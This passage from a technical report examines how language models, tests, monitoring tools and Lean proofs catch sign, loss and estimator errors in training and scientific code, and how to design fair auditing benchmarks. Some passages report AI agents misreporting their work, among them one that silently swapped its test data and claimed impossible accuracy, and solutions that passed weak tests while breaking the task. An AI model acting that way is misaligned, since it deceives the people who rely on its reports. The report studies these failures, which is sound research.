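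GPT-5 did much worse on a harder set of errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed each paper's main claims and then altered the text so that a claim no longer held. The benchmark contains 713 altered papers, each with one error. Five models read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, in order of importance.

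| Model | Error in the first passage named | Error in the first three | Error in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The last column partly reflects how many passages the models named. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically named nine, and Gemini only four. A developer who checked every passage GPT-5 named would read eight or nine per paper and still miss the error more than half the time.

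The scores are also low because FLAWS was designed to exclude easy errors. Xi and colleagues had the model that inserted each error judge whether the error was too easy, which removed most of GPT-5's errors. They then asked the same model to find the remaining errors in the altered text and discarded those it found. At this stage, GPT-5 found 53% of its own errors and Gemini 47%. FLAWS therefore contains mainly errors that at least one strong model had already missed, and GPT-5 would probably find more than 39.1% of ordinary errors. Bianchi and colleagues reported a recall of 66.7%, and the gap shows how much recall depends on the choice of errors, although their checker also worked differently.

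Early scores were lowest on natural errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors that led to corrections or retractions of 83 published papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, and the others scored near zero. When models read the same papers eight times, they rarely found the same errors again.

A more recent test suggests considerable progress. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Two AI systems that checked each paper eight times still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that did not match a known one. Some of these may be real but not yet corrected, so the systems' precision is uncertain.

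### No direct test of sign, loss and estimator errors

As of early December 2026, no published test seems to isolate sign, loss or estimator errors in training code and measure how well language models find them. Several recent studies come close in different respects.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) isolates sign errors in models' own answers to linear algebra problems. It counts an error as a sign error only if the first wrong value has the correct size but the wrong sign. The study examines where these errors originate inside the model, not whether the model would notice one in someone else's program.

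*ATTUNE* (2026) puts faults into training runs and uses an automatic guard, rather than a model that reads the code, to detect them. The guard detected training targets that were off by one token, which raised the initial loss by at least 190%. It missed a loss mask off by one token, which changed the loss by only 2%, and a loss term that the researchers had set to zero, which did not change the recorded loss at all. An auditor reading the code might well notice a term multiplied by zero, but the study did not test this.

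The system that Wen and colleagues built at Amazon found 61 problems in the training of five models, 32 of them silent. Running checks revealed most of these problems, and nobody recorded how many of the 61 a model would have found by reading alone.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on finding errors by reading code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote short Python functions from brief descriptions. Dong kept 110 functions that passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, then read each function with its description and the visible tests. It flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of the faulty functions and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once. The newer GPT-6 Astra flagged 32.7% of the faulty functions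 and 10.7% of the correct ones in four readings.

These scores are low for such strong models and simple programs. One reason is that the functions had already passed some tests, so the obvious errors were gone. Another is that the descriptions often didn't specify the right answer. Three families of models never flagged 57 of the faulty functions, and two AI raters agreed that for 44 of these, the description didn't specify what the function should return. Like the 500-token limit, such errors depend on an aim that the auditor cannot see. The raters made their judgements after the results were known, and no person checked them.

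Recall was higher on scientific code, where the descriptions included the scientific background. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote individual steps of research calculations, and scientists' numerical tests determined which were correct. In a single reading, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 61.7% of the faulty steps and 19.8% of the correct ones. This is probably the best available indication of how a 2026 model would do on a mathematical routine in a training program, but it is rough because some of the benchmark's own tests are wrong.

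An auditor with the wrong idea of the code's aim can flag correct programs. An earlier version of the instructions opened with the whole research problem, although the code under review was meant to solve only one step. Over eight readings, Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because the step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the instructions around the step. On the same programs, the share of correct ones flagged fell to 36.0%, and recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%.

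Dong also tested whether Terra would notice a wrong result when no document contradicted it. In each of 25 cases, Dong made the same change to a number in the program's log, the results file and the report. Terra flagged 23 of the 25, 21 of them for a sound reason, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case it calculated a KL divergence of 1 where the report gave 1,000. So a current model will sometimes derive a result without being asked.

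It had a wrong number to check, however, whereas a biased gradient such as that of k3 may leave every logged value correct.

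## Tests, comparisons and proofs as checks on the mathematics

A test can show that a gradient is wrong even when every logged value is correct, and a proof can rule out some errors for all possible inputs. Both compare the program with a reference, such as a formula, a second program or a known answer. They miss any error that the program shares with the reference, so the errors they catch depend heavily on which reference is chosen.

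### Two ways to test a gradient

The standard test uses finite differences. The tester moves a parameter θ a small distance h in each direction and measures how much the loss L changes:

[L(θ + h) − L(θ − h)] / 2h

The finite-difference estimate should be close to the gradient that the program computes. For L = θ² at θ = 3, a step of h = 0.01 gives (9.0601 − 8.9401)/0.02 = 6, which matches the correct derivative, 2θ. If a programmer had written the derivative as θ, the program would return 3 and fail the test.

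Finite differences catch mistakes in code that computes derivatives. PyTorch differentiates most operations automatically, so these mistakes occur mainly where developers write a derivative by hand, often to make an operation faster. Testing several points makes the check more reliable, because a wrong derivative can match the right one at a single point by coincidence, as in the earlier example of log(1 + eˣ) at x = 0.

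The test does not check whether L is the right loss. If the policy loss is missing its minus sign, PyTorch correctly differentiates the wrong loss, and finite differences of that loss agree with the result. A mean of means passes the test for the same reason.

A biased gradient can also pass a finite-difference test. In the earlier case with two possible answers, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the model in training gives it 0.5. Suppose the program uses k3 as the loss and has sampled equal numbers of both answers. If the tester keeps those answers and shifts θ by 0.01 each way, the finite difference is −0.400, which matches the gradient PyTorch returns. But the true gradient of the KL divergence is −0.549. Both calculations leave out the effect of θ on how often the model writes each answer.

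Drawing new answers at each value of θ would include this effect, but the noise would hide it. The two average values of k3 differ by only 0.011, and the tester would need about 150,000 independent answers on each side to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that difference.

Exact enumeration avoids the noise by making the problem so small that the tester can list every possible answer. With two answers, the KL divergence is

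p log(p/0.9) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.1)

Shifting θ up and down by 0.01 gives 0.50535 and 0.51633, and the difference divided by 0.02 is −0.549. The tester then runs the program's gradient code once on each answer and averages the results, weighted by the answers' probabilities. With k3 in the loss, this average is −0.400. Neither calculation involves randomness, so chance can't explain the gap between −0.549 and −0.400.

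The same method works for whole batches. In the earlier example, the model answers a question correctly with probability 0.4 and writes five answers, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers. If the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other four, the average of the 32 gradients, weighted by probability, is 0.24, which is the true gradient of the average reward. If the programmer mistakenly includes the answer's own reward in the baseline, the result is 0.192. The reward's part of the gradient is then a fifth too small, which makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

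A small test problem exposes an error only if it includes the conditions that cause the error. The test needs answers of different lengths to catch a mean of means. A missing call to `zero_grad()` has no effect on the first update, so the test has to run at least two. A small test will not expose errors that occur only on many processors.

When a problem is too large to enumerate, a sampling check may still be enough. Selsam and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the average log-density of a standard normal distribution over draws from another normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In one dimension, the programmer has derived

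−½ (σ² − μ² + log 2π)

but the sign before μ² should be a plus. For μ = σ = 1, the faulty formula gives −0.92 and the correct one −1.92. An average over 10,000 random draws would typically land within a few hundredths of −1.92, so the error would be obvious. With μ = 0, the test would miss it.

A model auditor helps here mainly by writing the small problem. A developer can tell the model to enumerate a small case for every estimator, even those that don't look suspicious. The model then has to derive the objective from the developer's aim, because if it copies the formula from the code or from the GRPO paper, k3 in the loss will pass the check again.

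### Rules learned from healthy runs

TrainCheck, a monitoring tool by Jiang and colleagues, does not need a formula because it learns rules from programs that presumably work, such as official tutorials. It then checks whether another program follows those rules.

TrainCheck first records which functions the example programs call and how the model and optimiser change. It then looks for rules that fit five templates, such as two arrays always being equal, one call always coming before another, or a call always causing a certain change. If a rule holds only some of the time, TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the cases where it holds from those where it fails, and discards the rule if it finds none.

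The rule that catches the BLOOM error is that when the program copies a layer across processors rather than splitting it, the copies must have equal parameters. TrainCheck derived this rule from a run on two processors, although the original training used 384. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the error on a small scale, the faulty gradient clipping first took effect in the second iteration, and TrainCheck reported the error in the third.

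TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced silent errors within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, the accuracy and the size of the gradient caught only two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause of 10 of the 18 errors and pointed close to the cause of the other 8. The two errors it missed were a miscalculated number of steps that ended training early and a fault in the code that saves the model.

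TrainCheck also found six errors that Jiang and colleagues describe as previously unknown. They looked for open complaints on GitHub in which a user had noticed a symptom but nobody knew the cause, so the tool was explaining known symptoms. In one case, a user's model did not learn at all. TrainCheck reported that the optimiser's update step changed no parameters. The user had created the optimiser before another library replaced the model's parameters, so the optimiser still held the old ones.

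When TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six similar programs, fewer than 2% of its checks raised false alarms on programs without known bugs. A developer may still have to read many irrelevant reports. For the idle optimiser, TrainCheck had learned from a single, rather different program, and 48 of its 100 reports were unrelated to the error. Many of these were about a missing function that the model was never supposed to use.

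Most of the errors in this test were faults in how the parts of a program work together, not wrong formulas. TrainCheck stores only a hash of each array, a short code computed from its numbers, so it can tell whether two arrays are equal or whether one has changed, but not whether the values are right. It catches a missing `zero_grad()` because the usual order of calls is broken. A flipped sign, a mean of means or k3 would probably go undetected, because the program still clears the gradient, the optimiser still changes the parameters, and all copies still agree.

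The tool also needs correct examples of whatever the new program does. One of the 18 errors involved a special type of layer that appeared in only 1 of 15 tutorials, so rules learned from a random selection of tutorials usually missed the error. No tutorial will cover an estimator that a developer has just invented.

A model auditor could sort relevant reports from irrelevant ones and add rules derived from mathematics rather than from examples. One such rule is that the number of micro-batches must not change the gradient. Unsloth used this rule to track down the mean-of-means error.

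### Comparison with a second implementation

Comparing the actual numbers requires a second program that should produce the same ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, describe a system that does this for inference software, which runs finished models for users and has many optimisations that can cause errors without any warning. One error in vLLM, a popular inference program, cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a benchmark by nearly 30%. Developers pursued wrong explanations for months before finding that vLLM was limiting how much earlier text the model could use in every layer, instead of only in some.

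Ekka compares the fast program with a slower reference, usually Hugging Face's Transformers library. The two divide the model into parts differently, so a language model first works out which parts correspond. It then writes code that puts their outputs into the same layout. The comparison itself is ordinary arithmetic:

R = ‖fast − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖

Here "fast" and "reference" are the outputs of the two programs at the same low numerical precision, "exact" is the reference's output at full precision, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of the difference. If rounding is the only cause of disagreement, R is close to 1. In Gu and colleagues' measurements, R was below about 1.4 for at least 99% of correct parts and ranged from 3 to over 1,000 for faulty parts. Ekka flags the earliest part after which R stays above 1.5.

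Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real errors, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ekka included the faulty part among its three suspects in 80% of first attempts, and 88% of the time when it had five attempts. Two general coding agents that used the same model and had the bug report and the code did much worse. The model relied heavily on tools and worked examples for matching up the outputs. When Gu and colleagues removed them, first-attempt accuracy on nine of the errors fell from 84% to 39%. Ekka also diagnosed four open complaints, and the developers confirmed all four.

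TrainCheck monitors a training run and can flag problems on its own. Ekka is used only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it needs a correct reference, but comparing against that reference can catch wrong values that break none of TrainCheck's rules. Ekka does not examine gradients, but comparison also works for training. Limozin and colleagues found two errors by training the same model with separate software.

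Comparing two programs does not reveal a mistake that both contain. Two GRPO libraries that both put k3 in the loss produce the same biased gradient. Two libraries that both rely on DeepSpeed share its faults, however different the rest of their code is. Agreement is therefore evidence only about the parts written separately, and only against mistakes that the programmers would not both have made.

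Language models make a second implementation easy to write, but it may not be independent of the first. A model that reads the first program while writing the second is likely to copy its choices. It would be better to give the model only the objective, and better still to have someone else derive the formula.

The comparison can also be too lenient. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) collects eight projects in which AI agents worked on scientific software. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rewrote bayesm, a package of statistical models for studying consumer choice, in Rust. The basic rewrite matched the original's averages within a tolerance chosen in advance and ran more than twice as fast.

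The agents then added HART, an extension that lets people's preferences depend on their characteristics in more complicated ways. Their version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original HART software, but the averages for 11 of the 14 coefficients were outside the tolerance. The original adjusts how strongly it pulls each coefficient towards zero, and the agents had replaced this with one fixed number. A correlation does not change if every prediction is too high by the same amount or too large by the same factor, so it is a poor test of whether two programs compute the same thing.

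### Problems with known answers

The agents also added two methods that the original bayesm package did not have, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a variant called NUTS. Both draw random parameter values from a model's posterior, the distribution of values that are plausible given the data. They move through this distribution in steps, and work well only if the steps are large for parameters with a wide posterior and small for those with a narrow one. Li and colleagues checked both methods by comparing their averages with those of the rewrite's standard methods, but this did not catch every error.

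The function that set these scales should have returned each parameter's variance, but it returned 1 divided by the variance. The agents' code passed on the first model because all the parameters' posteriors had similar widths and a single overall step size made up for the error. In another model, one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others, so its variance was about 81 times as large. The function made that parameter's scale about 81 times smaller than the others instead of 81 times larger. The parameter barely moved, and the code failed the standard convergence checks.

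A further error came to light only through simulation-based calibration, which creates problems with known answers:

1. Draw "true" parameter values from the prior, the distribution that the model assumes before it sees any data.
2. Simulate data using those values.
3. Run the program on the simulated data to get draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value.

If the program is correct, the true value and the draws come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 99 independent draws, for example, each of the 100 possible ranks should come up 1% of the time.

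Li and colleagues repeated this 500 to 1,000 times per model. With NUTS, the ranks for one parameter were clearly lopsided, which revealed an error in how the method constructed its path. Earlier comparisons of averages had not detected the error because they did not include that parameter. After the correction, the ranks were even.

Calibration also misses some errors. If the simulation and the program use the same wrong formula for the data, the ranks are still evenly distributed. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes as well, because the true value is itself a draw from the prior.

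A similar test works for reinforcement learning on problems whose best solution is known. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 1. The formulas given earlier for the end points of training imply that the model should finish at 23% correct with the intended KL penalty and at 32% with k3 in the loss. If the sign of the penalty is flipped, the model goes to 100%. A run that takes seconds can therefore distinguish three programs whose reward curves all rise. At β = 0.1, however, a flipped sign would be almost impossible to detect, because the correct program already reaches 99.96%.

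According to OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), which summarizes the same eight projects, agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid, and they often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. In seven of the projects, people decided what counted as correct. In the eighth, the agent wrote its own checks, but its task was to make a program faster without changing the output at all, which is easy to verify. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to need less help.

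A failed test also requires judgement, because the test may be at fault, and an auditor who always trusts it can break working code. In one of the other projects, a program that inserts known mutations into DNA data, a faulty check reported a problem that did not exist, and the agent changed the program in response.

### Proving that a training procedure is correct

Every test covers a limited number of cases. A proof can cover all of them, if somebody can state exactly what the program should do. For Certigrad, the small training system that Selsam and colleagues built in 2017, the central statement is

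average of bprop(g, θ, X) = ∇ (average of cost(g, X))

where g describes the computation, θ is its parameter, X stands for the random values in one run, and `bprop` is the code that returns a gradient. In words, the gradient estimate is unbiased. Exact enumeration checks the same equation for one small problem, while the proof covers every computation that meets certain conditions, including those with infinitely many possible random values.

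Selsam and colleagues wrote this statement in Lean before they wrote the program. They began with a version of `bprop` that always returned zero, and used the points where the proof got stuck to work out what the code should return. They then wrote a faster version and proved that it gave the same results as the simple one. The proof exposed two mistakes in the additional code, even though that code was short.

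The proof also exposed gaps in the specification. The original statement was false because it did not require each step in the computation to have a unique name or the relevant functions to have derivatives. The theorem does not cover models that violate such conditions, so Selsam and colleagues wrote a further program to prove that their example model met them all.

Anyone relying on a proof also has to check what it assumes. Selsam and colleagues assumed standard mathematical facts without proving them, and they warn that one false assumption can invalidate all the proofs. For example, assuming x/x = 1 for every x, including zero, implies that 0 = 1, and Lean will then accept a proof of any statement.

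The proof applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. Selsam and colleagues accepted this gap and also relied on a matrix library that had not been proved correct. The finished system was practical on a small scale. On a standard set of images of handwritten digits, each pass through the data took only 7% longer than with TensorFlow, a widely used library.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings this approach closer to modern training code. It lets developers write models in Lean in a PyTorch-like style. The shape of each array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes. The system can also represent the rounding of 32-bit numbers. For speed, it uses graphics-processor code that the proofs do not cover, and it explicitly marks where their coverage ends.

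TorchLean's main theorem about gradients is that backpropagation, the procedure PyTorch's `backward()` carries out, computes the exact derivative for every supported program, provided that the derivative rule for each basic operation is right. Finite differences test the same property at a single point, so the theorem shares their limitation. It guarantees the derivative of whatever loss the developer wrote, even one with a missing minus sign. It would not rule out k3 as a loss either, since PyTorch differentiates k3 correctly. Ruling it out would require a theorem about averages over samples, like the one for Certigrad.

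George and colleagues point out that a certificate for a program that leaves out the wrong tokens or handles padding incorrectly is "still a certificate, but not for the intended computation". They also write reinforcement learning objectives as formal specifications so that things can be proved about them, but somebody still has to decide whether an objective expresses the aim. For example, no theorem about gradients can show that rewarding correct final answers will produce sound reasoning.

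With a Lean proof, a model auditor can search for the proof and then has much less to read, because the statement about `bprop` takes a few lines while the code and proof take far more. The auditor still has to check the statement, because it contains choices that Lean cannot check, such as whether the average is over answers from the current version of the model being trained or from an older one.

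### What a reader gains from logs and code

Tests and training runs leave records, which an auditor can read along with the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much such records help. They used research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. For each of four flaws, they assembled 100 projects with the flaw and 100 without, adding flaws by hand where there were too few natural ones. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, check for the flaw, given either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

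| Flaw | Recall, paper alone | False-alarm rate, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

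The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. The gain was largest for leaks, which are visible in the code that splits the data. Detecting selective reporting requires the logs, because a paper that reports the best of five runs can look identical to one that reports its only run.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is still too high for routine use. If 5% of projects had a given flaw, only about 12% of the auditor's reports of it would be right. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. All four flaws concern how researchers choose and use data, not the mathematics of a loss, so the study doesn't show whether training logs help a model find a biased gradient.

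Logs are more informative when the auditor knows what the numbers should be. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so no valid method could be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had often replaced the data with a smaller sample or with new data of its own, and it did not always mention this in its papers.

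## How to measure a model's auditing ability

GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs in one of Dong's tests and 61.7% in another. Recall depends on the test as well as the auditor, so the designers of a sound test have to control which errors it contains, which programs are treated as correct and what counts as a hit.

### Pairs of faulty and correct programs

An auditor that flags everything has perfect recall. A test can detect such an auditor by including two copies of each program, one with an error and one without, and showing the auditor one copy at a time. If the copies differ only in the error, length or style can't explain why an auditor flags one and passes the other.

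*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses 114 pairs of chip designs written in Verilog. Both designs in a pair have the same specification, but simulation confirmed that one works and the other does not. Of the 12 models tested, 11 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the faulty designs and 59% of the correct ones. It would have looked almost as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro if the test had included only faulty designs. But it judged both designs correctly in only 40% of pairs, compared with 94% for Gemini. Random guessing would get 25%.

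Comparisons between auditors also depend on how serious a problem must be to count as a flag. When Dong counted only problems that the auditor considered serious enough to block the code, Terra flagged 30.0% of faulty short Python functions and 16.0% of correct ones over eight readings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 3.6% and 3.3%. Counting every problem raised Terra's figures to 34.5% and 19.3% and Sonnet's to 59.1% and 34.0%, so Sonnet's recall was now higher than Terra's. A fair comparison would adjust each auditor's threshold until their false-alarm rates match.

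The prompt's instructions also affect measured accuracy. Mahmud first asked for a verdict followed by a reason, and in 15 answers a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

### Injected and natural errors

Injected errors take little effort to make, and the tester knows exactly where they are, but they may be too easy to find. For 42 of the chip designs, Mahmud had two faulty versions, one with a mistake that a model had made while writing the code and one with a single operator changed on purpose. The 12 models together missed the model's mistake in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the changed operator in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out more than a model's own mistake, which is part of code that looks right throughout.

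*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones. A language model wrote the injected bugs, which may make them more realistic than bugs made by swapping an operator. However, injected bugs that look natural can still be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Collections of natural errors have their own problems. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) examined 490 bugs from existing collections and found that only 47 met its conditions for realism. Only 54% of attempts to reproduce the bugs succeeded. Published errors are also limited to those that somebody noticed, and a model may have read about them in training. Testers can avoid many of these problems by having people and models write new programs and collecting their mistakes.

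### When the answer key is wrong

A test of auditing ability can only be as accurate as its labels of which programs are faulty. *SciCode*, the benchmark from which Dong took the scientific code, has models write research calculations step by step and runs tests on each step. By July 2026, the strongest models all scored about 60% or a little less, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor.

In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) traced this plateau to defects in the benchmark. They redid the science in all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which made the benchmark reject correct solutions. After they corrected the defects and dropped one unfixable problem, the accuracy of 12 models on subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and the share of whole problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%.

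Of those 192 defects, 78% required specialist knowledge to find. One reference solution had −2 where +2 belonged in a formula for rotations. The line looks plausible, but an expert can tell it is wrong because the resulting matrix doesn't preserve lengths. One test accepted only one of two valid sign conventions without specifying which. Another required closer numerical agreement than ordinary computer arithmetic can deliver.

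In an audit test, defects like these put correct programs among the supposedly faulty ones, and an auditor that rightly passes such a program gets a miss. Suppose an auditor really has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but a quarter of the "faulty" programs are correct. Its measured recall is then

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%

Terra's recall of 61.7% on scientific code may therefore be too low. But wrong labels explain little of GPT-5's failure to find most of the errors inserted in FLAWS, because Xi and colleagues judged 110 of the 118 inserted errors they checked to be valid.

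SciCode-Verified measures whether a model can write a correct calculation when it has the scientific background and knows what to compute, so high scores on it do not show that models audit well. Without the background, the accuracy of three leading models on individual steps fell from 92–97% to 80–83%. In one problem, all three used the textbook version of a method although the problem specified a different one. A model that did the same when auditing could pass a program that uses the textbook formula by mistake, or flag one that departs from it on purpose.

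Tests can also be too weak, so that faulty programs are counted as correct. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined 4,487 solutions by AI agents that had passed the tests of five programming benchmarks. For each solution, their system, TestJack, looks for requirements that the code may violate and writes a test for them. It keeps the test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes, and a second agent checks that the task required the behaviour. Of the 4,487 solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one new test. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one task, which was to make a compressed file smaller, the solution cut off the end of the file and made it unreadable, but passed because the official test checked only the file's length.

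If a test uses such solutions as its correct programs, an auditor that finds their faults appears to raise false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated a study in which models had rejected most of the correct programs. One of the original benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, along with 252 faulty ones. After a first check of the labels, six current models still had a false-alarm rate of 16.0%. Farrag then examined the "correct" programs that models had rejected and found real defects in many of them. Correcting the labels lowered the rate to 5.9%, which may be slightly too low because Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs.

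The same problem affects tests that inject errors into existing code. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) acknowledges that its scoring assumes the original code was free of security flaws, so a model that finds an existing flaw loses points. Even material made for a test can be faulty. Terra flagged 12 of 74 result files that Dong had prepared as correct, and 8 of those flags were right. Testers should read every flag on a supposedly correct program before they count it as a false alarm.

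Models can help check the answer key. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the best single model pinpointed 13 of 24 problems that experts had found in benchmarks, and five models together pinpointed 20. This helps an expert, but the problems they missed would still distort the scores.

### Location, explanation and effect

Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of Mahmud's faulty designs but correctly explained the error in only 41%. A test that scores only the verdict would also give it credit for designs it flagged without correctly explaining the error. To earn full marks, an auditor should have to locate the error, say what is wrong and predict the consequence. The test also has to limit how many locations an auditor may name, as FLAWS does, because otherwise an auditor could succeed by listing every line. If the error is a missing step, the auditor should get credit for naming that step.

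A proposed fix is easier to score than an explanation because the tester can run it. In Farrag's study, 93.1% of the fixes for correctly rejected programs passed the available tests. For training code, the tester can compare the repaired program's gradient with an exact gradient.

Errors also differ in how much damage they do, so a test should report both recall and the share of the total damage caused by the errors the auditor found. Suppose a test contains nine errors that each lower the trained model's score by 0.1 points and one that lowers it by 10 points. An auditor that finds only the nine small errors has a recall of 90%, but those errors account for just 8% of the total damage.

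To measure the damage from an error, the tester trains models with the faulty and the correct copy of the code. Results vary from run to run, so one run of each is rarely enough. If the error lowers the score by one point and the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the tester needs about 16 runs of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The damage also depends on the set-up, as with a mean of means, so the tester should state the data and settings used. It may barely show in the reward, as with a flipped KL penalty, so the tester should also measure how far the model drifts from its reference model.

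### Precision when errors are rare

Suppose a team makes 1,000 code changes, of which 20 are faulty. Its auditor has a recall of 59%, about what a single GPT-5.4 agent achieved on SciCoQA, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The expected results are

errors found = 0.59 × 20 ≈ 12

errors missed = 0.41 × 20 ≈ 8

false alarms = 0.05 × 980 = 49

precision = 11.8 / (11.8 + 49) ≈ 19%

The same auditor would have a precision of 92% on a benchmark with 500 faulty and 500 correct programs, so testers have to recalculate precision for the share of faulty changes they expect in practice. If 20 in 1,000 changes were faulty, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% for half of its reports to be right.

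Even when a model has excellent recall, many of the programs it rejects can be correct if few submissions are faulty. The six models in Farrag's study found about 99% of the faulty programs when asked to explain and fix them, but they also wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, correct programs would make up 12% of rejections if 30% of submissions were faulty, 35% if 10% were, and 74% if 2% were.

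### How many programs a test needs

The best models in the original SciCoQA study found 43 of 92 real mismatches, or 46.7%. A different set of 92 mismatches of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error is

√(0.467 × 0.533 / 92) ≈ 0.052

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 37% to 57%. For the 22 mismatches that concern a loss, the interval would be about 20 points either way. Halving an interval takes four times as many cases.

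The false-alarm rate needs precise measurement too. If an auditor flags 15 of 300 correct programs, its measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8%. For the 1,000 code changes above, precision could then be from 13% to 29%, even if the recall of 59% were exact.

Similar programs add less information than the same number of dissimilar ones. The 533 pairs in the benchmark with the idle tests came from only 91 tasks. Each supposedly correct program appeared about six times, so one wrong label could count against an auditor about six times.

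When two auditors review the same programs, the tester should look at the cases where they disagree. For example, one auditor might find 15 errors that the other misses, and miss 5 that the other finds. Two equally good auditors would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. A split of 11 to 9 would be almost no evidence that either is better.

Repeating the same question does not replace testing a larger set of programs. Mahmud asked three models about each design five times. All five answers agreed in 93% to 94% of cases, and taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy. A better check is to change details that should not affect the answer, such as variable names, the order of terms or the file that contains a function.

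An auditor that finds 80% of the errors on average across five such variants may be finding the same ones every time. If its misses were independent, combining everything it flagged in the five readings would catch nearly all the errors. But if its false alarms were also independent, combining them would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 23%. The test should therefore report both the average and how many errors the auditor found in all five variants.

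### Familiar papers, partial judges and self-written errors

Writing new programs for a test reduces the advantage of having seen a paper or its code in training, but a model can also have learned about a particular mistake. Many articles discuss k3 in the loss, so recognising it does not show that a model can derive a gradient. A less familiar estimator would be a better test:

k = 1 − w − log w

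Here w is again q(y)/p(y). Like k3, k averages to the correct KL divergence. But when a program uses k as a loss, the average gradient is the negative of k3's. In the case with two answers and p = 0.5, it is +0.400 instead of −0.400, so the penalty pushes the model away from its reference. An auditor that remembers only the usual criticism of k3 would have to derive the sign reversal.

Language models often judge whether an auditor's report matches the known error, and these judges can favour related models. SciCoQA's judge, GPT-OSS 20B, was also one of the auditors and slightly outscored the larger version of the same model. Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute this partly to the judge's preference for its own answers. In Mahmud's study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rated explanations by their own company's models more favourably, Sonnet by up to 9 points. Mahmud used a third company's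 model to settle disagreements, and a person then checked every explanation labelled false.

Testers can also check the judges. Farrag rewrote 30 explanations to blame the wrong line, and the judges rejected all of them.

A model may also have an unfair advantage in finding errors it wrote, as GPT-5 seems to have had on SciCoQA's synthetic cases. FLAWS filters out errors that their author can find, which puts that author at a disadvantage instead. The simplest remedy is to use errors from several people and models, and to leave the errors an auditor wrote out of its score.

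### A test for sign, loss and estimator errors

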